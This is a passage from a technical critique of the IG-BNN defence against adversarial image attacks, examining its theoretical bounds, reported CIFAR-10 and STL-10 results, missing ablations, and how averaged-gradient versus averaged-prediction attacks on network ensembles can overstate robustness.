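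The bound also applies only to the particular attacked images on which it is evaluated. To use it as a guarantee, a defender would have to evaluate the right-hand side at the worst perturbation within the budget. PGD may miss that perturbation, and the bound at one perturbation does not constrain the gap at another. The appendix begins with a supremum (a worst case), but it doesn't specify what the supremum ranges over and drops it halfway through. The argument also doesn't cover new images. R and R_adv are averages over the given dataset, and extending them to unseen data would require a separate result, such as a PAC-Bayes bound.

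The theorem's classifier differs slightly from the one the defence uses. It picks a network at random and then draws a label at random from that network's probabilities, while the defence averages the ten predictions and returns the most probable class. If the average prediction moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the theorem's gap is only 0.02, but the defence goes from right to wrong. The defence can be wrong only if the average probability of the correct label is at most one half, so its error rate under attack is at most 2R_adv. This bound is useful only if R_adv is already quite small.

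The training loss also differs from the quantity in the bound. H(p, q) compares the attacked prediction with the network's own clean prediction, while training compares it with the correct label. Doan and colleagues make this switch on the ground that the correct label is available during training. A more elementary argument supports it better. For any probability q_y, 1 − q_y ≤ −log q_y, and averaging over images and networks gives

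R_adv ≤ average cross-entropy loss on the attacked images

A low training loss therefore limits the adversarial risk directly, so neither the clean risk nor the theorem is needed. The same is true of ordinary adversarial training.

### Adding the penalty to the bound

The theorem that Doan and colleagues state in the main text includes the penalty:

|R_adv − R| ≤ 1 − E_x[ exp( −E_θ[ H(p, q) ] − λ · |IG(x) − IG(x_adv)| ) ]

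They then replace 1 − exp(−z) with the larger but simpler z to avoid numerical problems. The result is the cross-entropy plus λ times the gap in information gain, which is the same as L_IG except for the switch to the correct label. This similarity is how the theorem is meant to justify the training objective.

The inequality is true, but it is weaker than the one without the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so including it can only make the exponential smaller and the right-hand side larger, which leaves the upper bound valid. The theorem would also hold with the image's file size in place of the information gain, and minimising the right-hand side would then seem to call for smaller files.

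In the earlier example, both networks predict (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image, and the attack fools one of them. The average probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the true gap is 0.4.

| Penalty weight | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.70 |
| λ = 5 (CIFAR-10 setting) | 0.95 |
| λ = 20 (STL-10 setting) | 0.9998 |

The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the last bound is almost uninformative. For any set of networks, the formula gives its best bound when λ = 0, so the theorem provides no reason to add the penalty.

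Doan and colleagues claim in their abstract that minimising the information-gain objective "allows the adversarial risk to approach the conventional empirical risk". The penalty alone cannot ensure this. If an attack changes every network's prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the information gain stays at 0 while the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The two risks do approach each other if the cross-entropy H(p, q) goes to 0, but that guarantee does not depend on the penalty.

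As stated, the bound with the penalty is never tighter than the bound in the thesis's malware chapter, although the thesis presents the penalty as a way to tighten it. The malware bound is the same inequality without the penalty, and its right-hand side is no larger for any set of networks.

### The reversed inequality

The appendix tries to do better. It starts from the valid cross-entropy bound and claims to reach a tighter one:

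|R_adv − R| ≤ 1 − E_x[ exp( −E_θ[ KL(p ‖ q) ] − λ · |IG(x) − IG(x_adv)| ) ]

This uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) where the main text uses the cross-entropy H(p, q). The divergence is smaller by the entropy of the clean prediction, since H(p, q) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p). It is 0 when p and q are identical, which would remove the looseness described above.

The derivation shows that

−E_θ[ H(p, q) ] ≤ −E_θ[ KL(p ‖ q) ] − λ · |IG(x) − IG(x_adv)|

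and substitutes the right-hand side for the left inside the function 1 − exp(·). That function decreases, so a larger argument gives a smaller value. The substitution replaces a valid upper bound on the gap with a smaller number, and the appendix takes the smaller number to be a tighter upper bound. But if a gap is at most 0.3, and 0.1 is less than 0.3, it does not follow that the gap is at most 0.1. A valid substitution would need an inequality in the other direction.

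One network and one image are enough to show that the result is false. Suppose the network predicts (0.5, 0.5) for the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) for the attacked image, and the correct label is the second class. The risk rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the gap is 0.10. With only one network, both information gains are 0 and the penalty drops out, whatever the value of λ. The divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

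and the stated bound is 1 − exp(−0.0204) ≈ 0.020. The true gap is five times as large. Ten networks that all make these predictions give the same result, so the failure does not depend on having a single particle.

The bound's failure does not depend on unusual numbers either. For small changes in a prediction, the divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while the risk gap shrinks only in proportion to it. If the attacked prediction is (0.51, 0.49), the gap is 0.01 and the stated bound is about 0.0002, which is too small by a factor of 50. The formula therefore understates the gap by the largest factor when the attack has little effect, which is the aim of a good defence.

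The inequality that proves the appendix's result also fails for the values of λ that Doan and colleagues use. The proof does not leave λ free. When the attack increases the information gain, the proof sets λ equal to the average entropy of the clean predictions divided by the increase. This value differs from image to image and changes as the networks train. The text then says that in practice λ is tuned. A tuned λ satisfies the inequality only if

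λ · |IG(x) − IG(x_adv)| ≤ average entropy of the clean predictions

In the example where the attack fools one of two networks, the clean entropy is 0.33 and the gap in information gain is 0.37, so λ could be at most 0.88. The experiments used λ values of 5 and 20. When the attack reduces the information gain, the proof's formula makes λ negative (or zero, if the clean predictions are completely certain), but the theorem requires λ ≥ 0.

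### A version that works

A correct bound based on the divergence already exists. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality says that the probabilities that p and q give to any event differ by at most √(1 − exp(−KL(p ‖ q))). Choosing the event "the label is y" turns this into a bound on the risk gap. The expression under the square root bends downwards as a function of the divergence, and so does its square root, so the average over networks can move inside as before:

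|R_adv − R| ≤ E_x[ √( 1 − exp( −E_θ[ KL(p ‖ q) ] ) ) ]

Without the penalty, the appendix's formula is the correct bound with the square root missing. In the counterexample, the correct bound is √0.0202 ≈ 0.14, which is above the true gap of 0.10. Pinsker's inequality, another standard result, gives √(KL/2) ≈ 0.101, which is almost exact here, but it becomes useless for large divergences.

The corrected bound is 0 when the attack changes nothing, so it does not penalize a network for being uncertain. It also suggests training with the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the divergence between each network's clean and attacked predictions, which differs from the objective that Doan and colleagues chose. This penalty would be large when an attack fools every network at once. In the three-row example, it would be 0 in the first row, 0.88 on average in the second and 1.76 in the third, where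 the information-gain penalty returns to 0.

The information-gain penalty may still help in practice. In Doan and colleagues' ablation on STL-10, adding it to SVGD raised accuracy under attack from 36.6% to 48.2% at a budget of 0.035. If that gain holds up under stronger attacks, something other than the theorem must explain it. For example, the penalty brings clean images into training and makes the networks' predictions under attack more alike, either of which could contribute.

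Doan and colleagues also tested their conjecture in reverse, by training networks on STL-10 to maximise the difference in information gain. Both clean and robust accuracy deteriorated. This is weak support for the conjecture, because the reversed term could ruin training even if the original penalty did nothing useful. With ten networks and ten classes, the information gain can reach log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, so with λ = 20 the reward for inconsistency could be as high as 46, while the cross-entropy loss for random guessing is 2.30. A more informative comparison would replace the penalty with the divergence between clean and attacked predictions and keep everything else the same.

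## Robustness gains reported on images

The theorem does not explain why SVGD or the information-gain penalty should make networks more robust, so the case for IG-BNN depends on its experiments. Doan and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on STL-10, which has 8,000 test images of 96 × 96 pixels. They took both networks, the attack settings and the range of budgets from Liu and colleagues' work on Adv-BNN so that they could compare the methods directly.

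The test attack is PGD with 20 steps, twice as many as in training, and uses the gradient averaged over the ten networks. Its perturbation budget goes up to 0.07, more than double the training budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
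| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7 | 64.2 | 37.7 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | IG-BNN | 83.6 | 75.5 | 50.2 | 26.8 | 16.9 |
| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2 | 46.7 | 27.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| STL-10 | IG-BNN | 64.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 27.3 |

At an attack budget of 0.035, IG-BNN beats adversarial training by 19.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20.8 on STL-10, and beats Adv-BNN by 12.5 and 16.8 points. It is also the most accurate of the three on clean images, although averaging several networks tends to raise clean accuracy anyway. At the largest budget, its lead over adversarial training shrinks to 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 but stays at about 20 on STL-10.

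### The ℓ2 test

Doan and colleagues also ran two other attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks. Under one-step FGSM, accuracy was 55.7% at 0.035 and 28.9% at 0.07. Both figures are higher than under PGD, as expected from a weaker attack. Under an ℓ2 attack, accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.6% on clean images to 83.5% at the smallest budget and 83.1% at the largest.

The ℓ2 result looks impressive only because the budgets are tiny, so it gives little support to the claim that the robustness carries over to ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The largest budget here is 0.07, while CIFAR-10 experiments usually allow 0.5, about seven times as much. If an attacker spreads a length of 0.07 evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of an image, each value changes by 0.07/√3072 ≈ 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The ℓ∞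 attack at 0.035 can produce a much larger perturbation, with a length of 0.035 × √3072 ≈ 1.94.

### Where the baseline scores come from

All ten scores for adversarial training match those that Liu and colleagues published in 2018, so Doan and colleagues seem to have reused them. The clean scores for Adv-BNN match too, but its scores under attack are lower than the original ones:

| Dataset | Attack on Adv-BNN | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
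|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 68.7 | 45.4 | 26.9 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Averaged gradient | 64.2 | 37.7 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| STL-10 | Original | 51.8 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 |
| STL-10 | Averaged gradient | 47.9 | 31.4 | 16.7 | 9.1 |

The original attack drew one new set of weights at each step, which gives a noisy gradient. When the gradient is averaged over several sets of weights, Adv-BNN's lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 falls from 14.3 points to 6.6 at a budget of 0.035, and at 0.07 Adv-BNN does slightly worse. Comparing scores from different papers can therefore be misleading. At 0.07, Adv-BNN's originally reported accuracy of 18.6% is higher than IG-BNN's 16.9%, but under the same attack IG-BNN is about twice as accurate.

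Liu and colleagues also tested Adv-BNN on ImageNet-143, which has 64 × 64 images in 143 classes. At an attack budget of 0.01, Adv-BNN scored 39.3% and adversarial training scored 23.0%. These scores also come from the original attack, so they probably overstate the gain.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, was the first to re-test Adv-BNN with averaged gradients. The test used STL-10, 150 attack steps and 40 sampled networks per prediction. Zimmermann also retuned ordinary adversarial training and trained a new version of Adv-BNN on the stronger attack. In the table below, the single networks are attacked with ordinary PGD because they have no randomness to average over.

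| STL-10 | Clean | 0.035 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original settings | 63.2 | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged gradients | 53.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

The retuned single network matches the original Adv-BNN at 0.035 and outperforms it at 0.07. Zimmermann found no strong evidence that the Bayesian version was more robust. Feng and colleagues add that Adv-BNN's remaining robustness may come entirely from its adversarial training.

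Retuning alone raised the baseline's robust accuracy by 3.2 points at a perturbation size of 0.035, but lowered its clean accuracy by 9.3 points. IG-BNN's lead on STL-10 would be 17.6 points over the retuned network, instead of 20.8. Most of the reported gain therefore remains against a better baseline, at least under this attack.

The CIFAR-10 baseline may be weaker still. Interpolating between the budgets in the main table gives about 36% for adversarial training and about 55% for IG-BNN at the benchmark budget of 8/255. Single networks elsewhere have scored higher than 36%. The one-step method in Ding and colleagues' comparison reached 43.7% under PGD, and the RobustBench entry for Mądry and colleagues' method has 44.04% under the stronger AutoAttack. The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough, but a better single network might close about 8 points of the 19-point gap between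 adversarial training and IG-BNN.

### How much of the gain comes from SVGD

Doan and colleagues ran an ablation on STL-10, changing one component at a time. They started with Adv-BNN's fitted Gaussian, replaced it with SVGD, and then added the information-gain penalty.

| Budget | Gaussian | SVGD | SVGD + penalty | Gain from SVGD | Gain from penalty | SVGD's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
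| Clean | 59.9 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 84% |
| 0.015 | 47.9 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 52% |
| 0.035 | 31.4 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 | 11.6 | 31% |
| 0.055 | 16.7 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 42% |
| 0.07 | 9.1 | 19.4 | 27.3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 57% |

At the headline budget of 0.035, SVGD contributes about 5 points of the 17-point gain, and the penalty contributes the other 12. SVGD's share is larger at every other budget, and more than half at 0.015 and 0.07, so the 0.035 result alone understates its importance.

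The split also depends on the order of the steps. Two inference methods, each with or without the penalty, give four combinations, but the ablation omits the Gaussian with the penalty. If the penalty worked nearly as well with a Gaussian, SVGD would matter little to its success. Some of those 12 points would be due to SVGD if the penalty had no effect there. This fourth run would also have tested the claim that the penalty needs diverse particles.

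The step from the Gaussian to SVGD probably changes the training attack as well. The Gaussian's scores are those of Adv-BNN in the main table, and its clean accuracy matches the network that Liu and colleagues trained on the original attack. The SVGD particles trained on averaged gradients. Zimmermann's last row gives an idea of how much this matters. Against an Adv-BNN trained on averaged gradients, SVGD's lead would be 5.4 points at 0.035, almost the same as before, but only 6.0 points at 0.07, down from 10.3. (That version of Adv-BNN also has 10 points less clean accuracy than the SVGD networks, and it faced a longer attack.)

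The random choice of test images is unlikely to explain the 5-point gain. With 8,000 images, the standard error is about 0.5 points for a score near one third and about 0.75 points for the difference between two such scores. The penalty's 0.7-point gain on clean images, however, could easily be noise. These estimates leave out variation between training runs, which may well be larger. Its size is unknown because the tables have no error bars.

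### The runs that are missing

Even if the 5 points are real, the ablation cannot show that they come from a better approximation of the posterior, because replacing the Gaussian with SVGD changes several things at once. The defence gets ten complete networks instead of one mean and one spread per weight, so it has five times as many trained parameters. The networks can also occupy separate regions of weight space, and their training adds gradient sharing and a repulsive term. A deep ensemble also has several complete networks that can occupy separate regions, without using any Stein variational method.

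The most informative comparison would be with ten adversarially trained networks with no interaction between them, averaged at test time and attacked in the same way. Doan and colleagues do not include one. It would not have needed much more computation than their own method, IG-BNN, because a ten-step attack on each of ten networks takes 100 input gradients per image, the same number that IG-BNN needs for its shared attack.

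A run with the repulsion weight γ set to 0 is also missing. It would test only the repulsion, because the kernel would still mix the networks' gradients. If accuracy stayed the same, repulsion would be unnecessary, but gradient sharing might still help. The earlier estimate that the repulsive force is tiny at these settings suggests that accuracy would probably stay the same. A plain ensemble removes both repulsion and gradient sharing, so the two runs together would separate their effects.

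There is no ablation on CIFAR-10, so the 12.5-point lead over Adv-BNN there could come mostly from SVGD, mostly from the penalty, or from using ten networks. The STL-10 ablation is a poor guide to CIFAR-10 because the network is different, the training set is a tenth of the size, and the penalty weight is four times as large. Doan's thesis repeats the same tables and adds no CIFAR-10 ablation.

Size could also explain the gains, because ten copies of VGG-16 have about 150 million weights, ten times as many as the single baseline network. A fair test would also include one network with as many weights as all ten copies combined.

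### Other particle methods on images

Published tests that train repelling networks on attacked images appear to be rare. *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported significantly better robustness than earlier approximate Bayesian networks. It tested a small network on MNIST, under a targeted attack that repeats FGSM steps, and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The paper built on the hypothesis that Bayesian networks resist attacks because they represent uncertainty about their weights. Feng and colleagues' results later contradicted this hypothesis.

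Doan, Shamsi and colleagues later compared SVGD with a plain ensemble on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The comparison does not fill the gap left by the 2022 experiments, because it used only one-step FGSM attacks and the paper describes no adversarial training.

### Adversarially trained ensembles

Work on ensembles comes closer to the missing comparison. In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of eight small residual networks (ResNet-20). They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows five existing methods and the best result from their own addition, iGAT. Each ensemble averages its members' predictions.

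| Method | What makes the members differ | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | Dissimilar loss gradients, plus smoothing | 83.15 | 12.32 | 9.10 |
| GAL | Dissimilar loss gradients | 80.85 | 41.72 | 36.76 |
| ADP | Dissimilar predictions | 82.14 | 39.63 | 35.53 |
| DVERGE | Each member trains on the others' weaknesses | 85.12 | 41.39 | 39.20 |
| CLDL | Dissimilar predictions and gradients | 84.15 | 45.32 | 37.04 |
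| ADP with iGAT | As ADP, with attacks divided among members | 84.96 | 46.27 | 40.36 |

GAL and TRS both push the members' gradients apart, but their scores under PGD differ by 29 points, so this kind of diversity does not determine robustness on its own. Other parts of the training probably also matter.

IG-BNN's interpolated 55% at this budget is higher than any PGD score in the table, but IG-BNN is also much larger. A ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights, so a set of eight has about 2 million, roughly a seventieth of IG-BNN's total. The comparison therefore cannot show whether SVGD is better than these other ways of making networks differ. The scores in the table are also 2 to 8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and Doan and colleagues report no AutoAttack score.

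Deng and Mu also prove that averaging can help without any repulsion. Their theorem shows that the average of two networks has a lower expected error than a single network on pairs of similar inputs from different classes, under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and the accuracy of each network. The result covers only simple layered networks and such pairs, so it doesn't predict how large the benefit would be for ten copies of VGG-16.

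The iGAT experiments also suggest that robustness depends on which members train on which attacked images. iGAT attacks the ensemble as a whole, then assigns each attacked image to one member, usually one that already gives the correct class a relatively high probability. This scored 46.25% under PGD in the ablation, compared with 42.60% when images were assigned at random and 41.31% when assignment favoured the members that did worst on them. That 5-point range is about as large as SVGD's gain on STL-10 at 0.035.

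*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) gives more direct evidence against training every member on a shared attack. Its ensemble represents each CIFAR-10 class by a string of bits and trains a separate binary classifier for each bit. When each classifier trained on attacks against itself, the ensemble had 80.7% clean accuracy and 41.6% accuracy under a PGD attack on the whole ensemble with a budget of 0.031. When the classifiers trained on attacks against the whole ensemble, clean accuracy was similar, but accuracy under the same PGD attack was only 34.2%. The paper's explanation is that shared attacks do not force each classifier to learn equally robust features.

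IG-BNN trains all ten networks on a shared attack. Its networks are ten-class rather than binary classifiers, so the same 7-point loss may not apply. But if even part of it does, a plain ensemble of ten separately trained networks could match or beat the SVGD particles, and would be a harder baseline than Adv-BNN or a single adversarially trained network.

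## How a set of networks must be attacked to test it

IG-BNN's 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.035 was measured against one attack, and a better attack could lower it. An attack on a single network follows the gradient of that network's loss, but an attacker facing ten networks has to decide how to combine ten losses. This decision matters most when the networks disagree, and SVGD's repulsive term is meant to increase their disagreement.

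### Two ways to combine the gradients

Let pⱼ be the probability that network j gives to the correct class for the current attacked image. Its loss is Lⱼ = −log pⱼ. The averaged-gradient attack computes each network's loss gradient with respect to the image and steps along the mean:

G_grad = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ Lⱼ

The averaged-prediction attack starts from what the defence outputs. It averages the probabilities to get p̄ = (1/n) Σⱼ pⱼ, and then takes the gradient of the loss of that average:

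G_pred = ∇ₓ( −log p̄ ) = −(1/p̄) · (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ pⱼ

Since Lⱼ = −log pⱼ, we can replace ∇ₓ pⱼ with −pⱼ ∇ₓ Lⱼ, which gives

G_pred = Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ₓ Lⱼ, where wⱼ = pⱼ / Σₖ pₖ

Both attacks therefore use the same ten gradients. The averaged-gradient attack weights them equally, while the averaged-prediction attack weights each network's gradient by the probability that network assigns to the correct class, as a share of the total across all ten. A network that the attack has already fooled has a small share, so its gradient has little effect on the attack.

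Suppose there are two networks, which give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The weights wⱼ are then 0.989 and 0.011. The loss gradients also differ in length, because a network's loss is steeper when it is wrong. If zⱼ = log( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) ) is the log-odds of the correct class, then ∇ₓ Lⱼ = −(1 − pⱼ) ∇ₓ zⱼ. Assuming that the log-odds of both networks are equally sensitive to the image, the total weights are:

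| Attack | Network at 0.9 | Network at 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | 0.050 | 0.495 | 1 to 9.9 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.099 | 0.011 | 9.1 to 1 |

The averaged-gradient attack gives the network that is already wrong about ten times as much weight as the one that is still correct. PGD keeps only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel, so where the two networks' gradients have opposite signs, the pixel usually changes in the direction set by the wrong network's gradient. Those changes tend to make the other network more confident in the right answer. The averaged-prediction attack gives the correct network about nine times as much weight as the wrong one.

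With ten networks, the choice between averaging gradients and averaging predictions can decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose six networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and four give it 0.01. The average is 0.544, so the set still classifies the input correctly. Fooling one more network would lower the average to 0.455, which is enough if the fooled networks agree on a wrong class. The averaged-gradient attack puts 87% of its weight on the four networks that are already wrong, while the averaged-prediction attack puts 93% on the six that are still right.

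The averaged-gradient attack can also raise the average loss while barely changing the average prediction. In the two-network case, lowering the fooled network's probability for the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 2.3, but raises the loss of the average prediction by only 0.01.

Feng and colleagues call the averaged-gradient attack the weaker of the two when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. For such a loss, the average of the networks' losses is at least as large as the loss of their average prediction, so raising the first doesn't guarantee a rise in the second. The averaged-prediction attack may still be weaker on some images, because its weight on a network's log-odds gradient is proportional to pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). This weight is largest at pⱼ = 0.5, so the attack can give little weight to a very confident network and more to an uncertain one. A careful test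 would run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail.

If all the networks give the correct class the same probability, the two attacks are identical. The choice between them therefore probably matters less for networks sampled from one narrow Gaussian than for networks from different regions of weight space.

### The 97% that became 2%

A weak attack once made Bayesian neural networks look robust without adversarial training. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that averaging over the posterior cancels the input gradients that gradient-based attacks rely on. They sampled networks with HMC and fitted Gaussians with Bayes by Backprop. They attacked 500 images with FGSM and 15-step PGD at a budget of 0.1, averaging the gradients of 250 networks. On MNIST, the HMC networks kept 97.0% accuracy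 under PGD.

Carbone and colleagues also tried a random attack, which moves every pixel up or down by the full budget according to a coin flip. It did more damage than PGD in three of their four settings. On MNIST with HMC, it left 85.0% accuracy, 12 points less than PGD did. This shows that PGD was missing images within the budget that fool the networks, which is a standard symptom of gradient masking. Carbone and colleagues, however, took the result as confirmation that the gradients had vanished.

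Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found that it followed averaged gradients instead of attacking the averaged prediction. The networks' logits, the raw class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, were also so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, a PGD step leaves such a pixel unchanged, and the "attacked" image can be identical to the original.

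The third problem was a double softmax. Standard attack software is designed to take logits and apply the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network usually outputs probabilities because it averages them. Applying the softmax again flattens the probabilities. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% for one class becomes 23%, and the loss can range only from 1.46 for a perfect prediction to 2.46 for the worst one.

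Feng and colleagues repaired the attack by removing the extra softmax, attacking the averaged prediction, and dividing the logits by 100 while computing the perturbation. They then tested the attacked images on the original networks.

| MNIST networks | Attack | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Fitted Gaussian | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
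| Fitted Gaussian | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The HMC networks classified 95.89% of clean digits correctly in the re-test, so the original PGD attack had almost no effect. But the table overstates the effect of the repairs, because the re-test also used a budget of 0.3, three times the original, and 40 steps instead of 15. Nor does the table show how much each of the three errors contributed.

Results on Fashion-MNIST, where both groups used a budget of 0.1, suggest that the larger budget is not the main explanation. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy under PGD for their HMC networks, while Feng and colleagues measured 6.73% for their own. The architectures differ, but it is hard to attribute a gap of 76 points to that.

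### What the limit theorem still establishes

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the mathematics. The theory starts from the observation that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If a network fits the data perfectly, its loss has no gradient along that part, so any remaining gradient must point away from it, into regions where training gave the network no information.

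Suppose every training image has two pixels and the second is always 0. The function f(x) = x₁ + a·x₂ then fits the training data equally well for any a. An attacker can fool a network with a = 5 by changing the second pixel, and one with a = −5 by changing it in the opposite direction. If the posterior gives a and −a equal probability, the average prediction over the full posterior is x₁, so changing the second pixel has no effect on it, even though it can fool the individual networks.

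Carbone and colleagues presented this cancellation as a theorem for very large networks with unlimited data and an uninformative prior. They showed that every perfectly fitting network has a counterpart with the opposite slope, but the slopes cancel only if the posterior also gives the two kinds of network equal weight. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), the same six researchers describe the cancellation in the earlier work as a conjecture and prove a version of it.

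The proof by Bortolussi and colleagues assumes an infinitely wide Bayesian network, which behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average prediction has an explicit formula. It also assumes independent Gaussian priors on the weights, averaging over the exact posterior, and data that lie in a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin. Under these conditions, the average slope is exactly zero in every direction perpendicular to that subspace. They expect the result to hold approximately for data on a gently curved surface, since distant training points often have little influence on a prediction.

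The theorem concerns the mean gradient. Carbone and colleagues stress that the variance generally isn't zero, which limits what the theorem implies for a small set of networks. In the two-pixel example, suppose a varies across the posterior with a standard deviation of 5. The average of ten independent draws then has a standard deviation of 5/√10 ≈ 1.6. The set is about three times less sensitive to the second pixel than a typical member, but an attacker who knows the ten networks also knows the sign of the remaining slope, which is all that FGSM and PGD use. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could succeed for this reason even when the gradients are tiny.

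A zero gradient at the clean image doesn't rule out a wrong prediction elsewhere within the perturbation budget. PGD may still find a useful gradient by starting from a random point within that budget.

Carbone and colleagues observed that the average gradient shrinks as more networks are included, levelling off near zero at about 100 networks. But the average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is typically a tenth as long as each vector, so shrinkage alone is weak evidence that the gradients cancel exactly. The numerical zeros that Feng and colleagues found would make the gradients look even smaller.

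Bortolussi and colleagues report that their Bayesian networks were also substantially more robust than ordinary ones to attacks that don't use gradients. Bugs in the gradient code can't directly explain that result, but saturated outputs might, because an attack that searches by trial and error also works only if the predicted probabilities change when the input changes slightly.

### Bayesian networks under repaired attacks

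Feng and colleagues also trained new networks with four Bayesian methods. They attacked the average of ten sampled networks at each PGD step and measured accuracy with 100. The results on CIFAR-10, for a ResNet-18 at the benchmark budget of 8/255, show why one-step attacks are a poor test:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Fitted Gaussian | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
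| Function-space variational inference | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the networks' outputs instead of their weights. Under FGSM it looks nearly twice as robust as an ordinary network, but under PGD the advantage almost disappears. The small networks sampled with HMC were no more robust than an ordinary network of the same design. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, their accuracy fell from 99.26% to 0.57%, while the ordinary network's fell from 99.34% to 1.10%.

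These networks had only about 100,000 weights, so the robustness of exact posteriors for large networks remains unknown. At smaller budgets, accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, and Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for the two variational methods they compared with ordinary networks.

A Bayesian defence could instead use its uncertainty to reject suspicious inputs. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If the attack fools the networks on every image it changes, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that always rejects clean images first scores 12.5%. Their attack used 40 steps to cause a mistake and another 40 to raise the networks' confidence in it.

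On MNIST, the fitted Gaussian scored 20.28% and function-space inference scored 17.52%, so both mostly rejected the clean images. HMC scored 60.16% on MNIST, slightly better than chance, but only 41.30% on Fashion-MNIST. Better inference may therefore make detection harder to defeat without making it reliable.

IG-BNN would probably work poorly for this kind of detection. Its penalty trains the networks to disagree as much on an attacked image as on the clean one, which removes the difference that a detector based on disagreement would need.

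### Adv-BNN and the attack that had levelled off

A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, even if the defence was adversarially trained. Liu and colleagues tested Adv-BNN with an attack that followed single-sample gradients. When Zimmermann used gradients averaged over several samples instead, Adv-BNN's accuracy on STL-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.035 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%.

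Both attacks ran for 150 steps, and Zimmermann found that more steps did not increase their success. The original attack had therefore levelled off at 37.6% accuracy, even though a better search direction could lower accuracy by another 7 points. A plateau shows that extra steps would not improve an attack, but not that the attack has found the worst perturbation.

Zimmermann's stronger attack was the averaged-gradient attack. The averaged-prediction attack might lower Adv-BNN's accuracy further, though perhaps not by much, because Adv-BNN's sampled networks are variations on one network.

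*Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster way to attack a fitted Gaussian, which is to replace the distribution with one network that uses the mean of each weight. On MNIST, a single FGSM step against this network was about as effective as one that averaged five samples, and took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. However, PGD against the mean network was less effective than FGSM because the perturbations became too specific to that network.

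Attacking a single network with the average weights of the SVGD particles is unlikely to work. If the particles are in different regions of weight space, that network may classify badly, and its gradients would be little help in attacking the full set of networks.

Däubener and colleagues also ran into saturated probabilities, and avoided them with a loss that compares logits directly. For a set that averages probabilities, the attacker can get a similar benefit by computing log p̄ from the networks' log-probabilities, without first rounding each probability to 0 or 1. Giving the attack software log p̄ for each class as its logits also prevents the double softmax, because the software's softmax then returns exactly p̄.

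### The attack on IG-BNN

Doan and colleagues took Zimmermann's correction into account. The test attack printed in their paper averages the loss gradients of all ten particles, which is much better than attacking one particle at a time but puts too much weight on particles it has already fooled. Their code may differ from the printed formula, as published attack code sometimes does.

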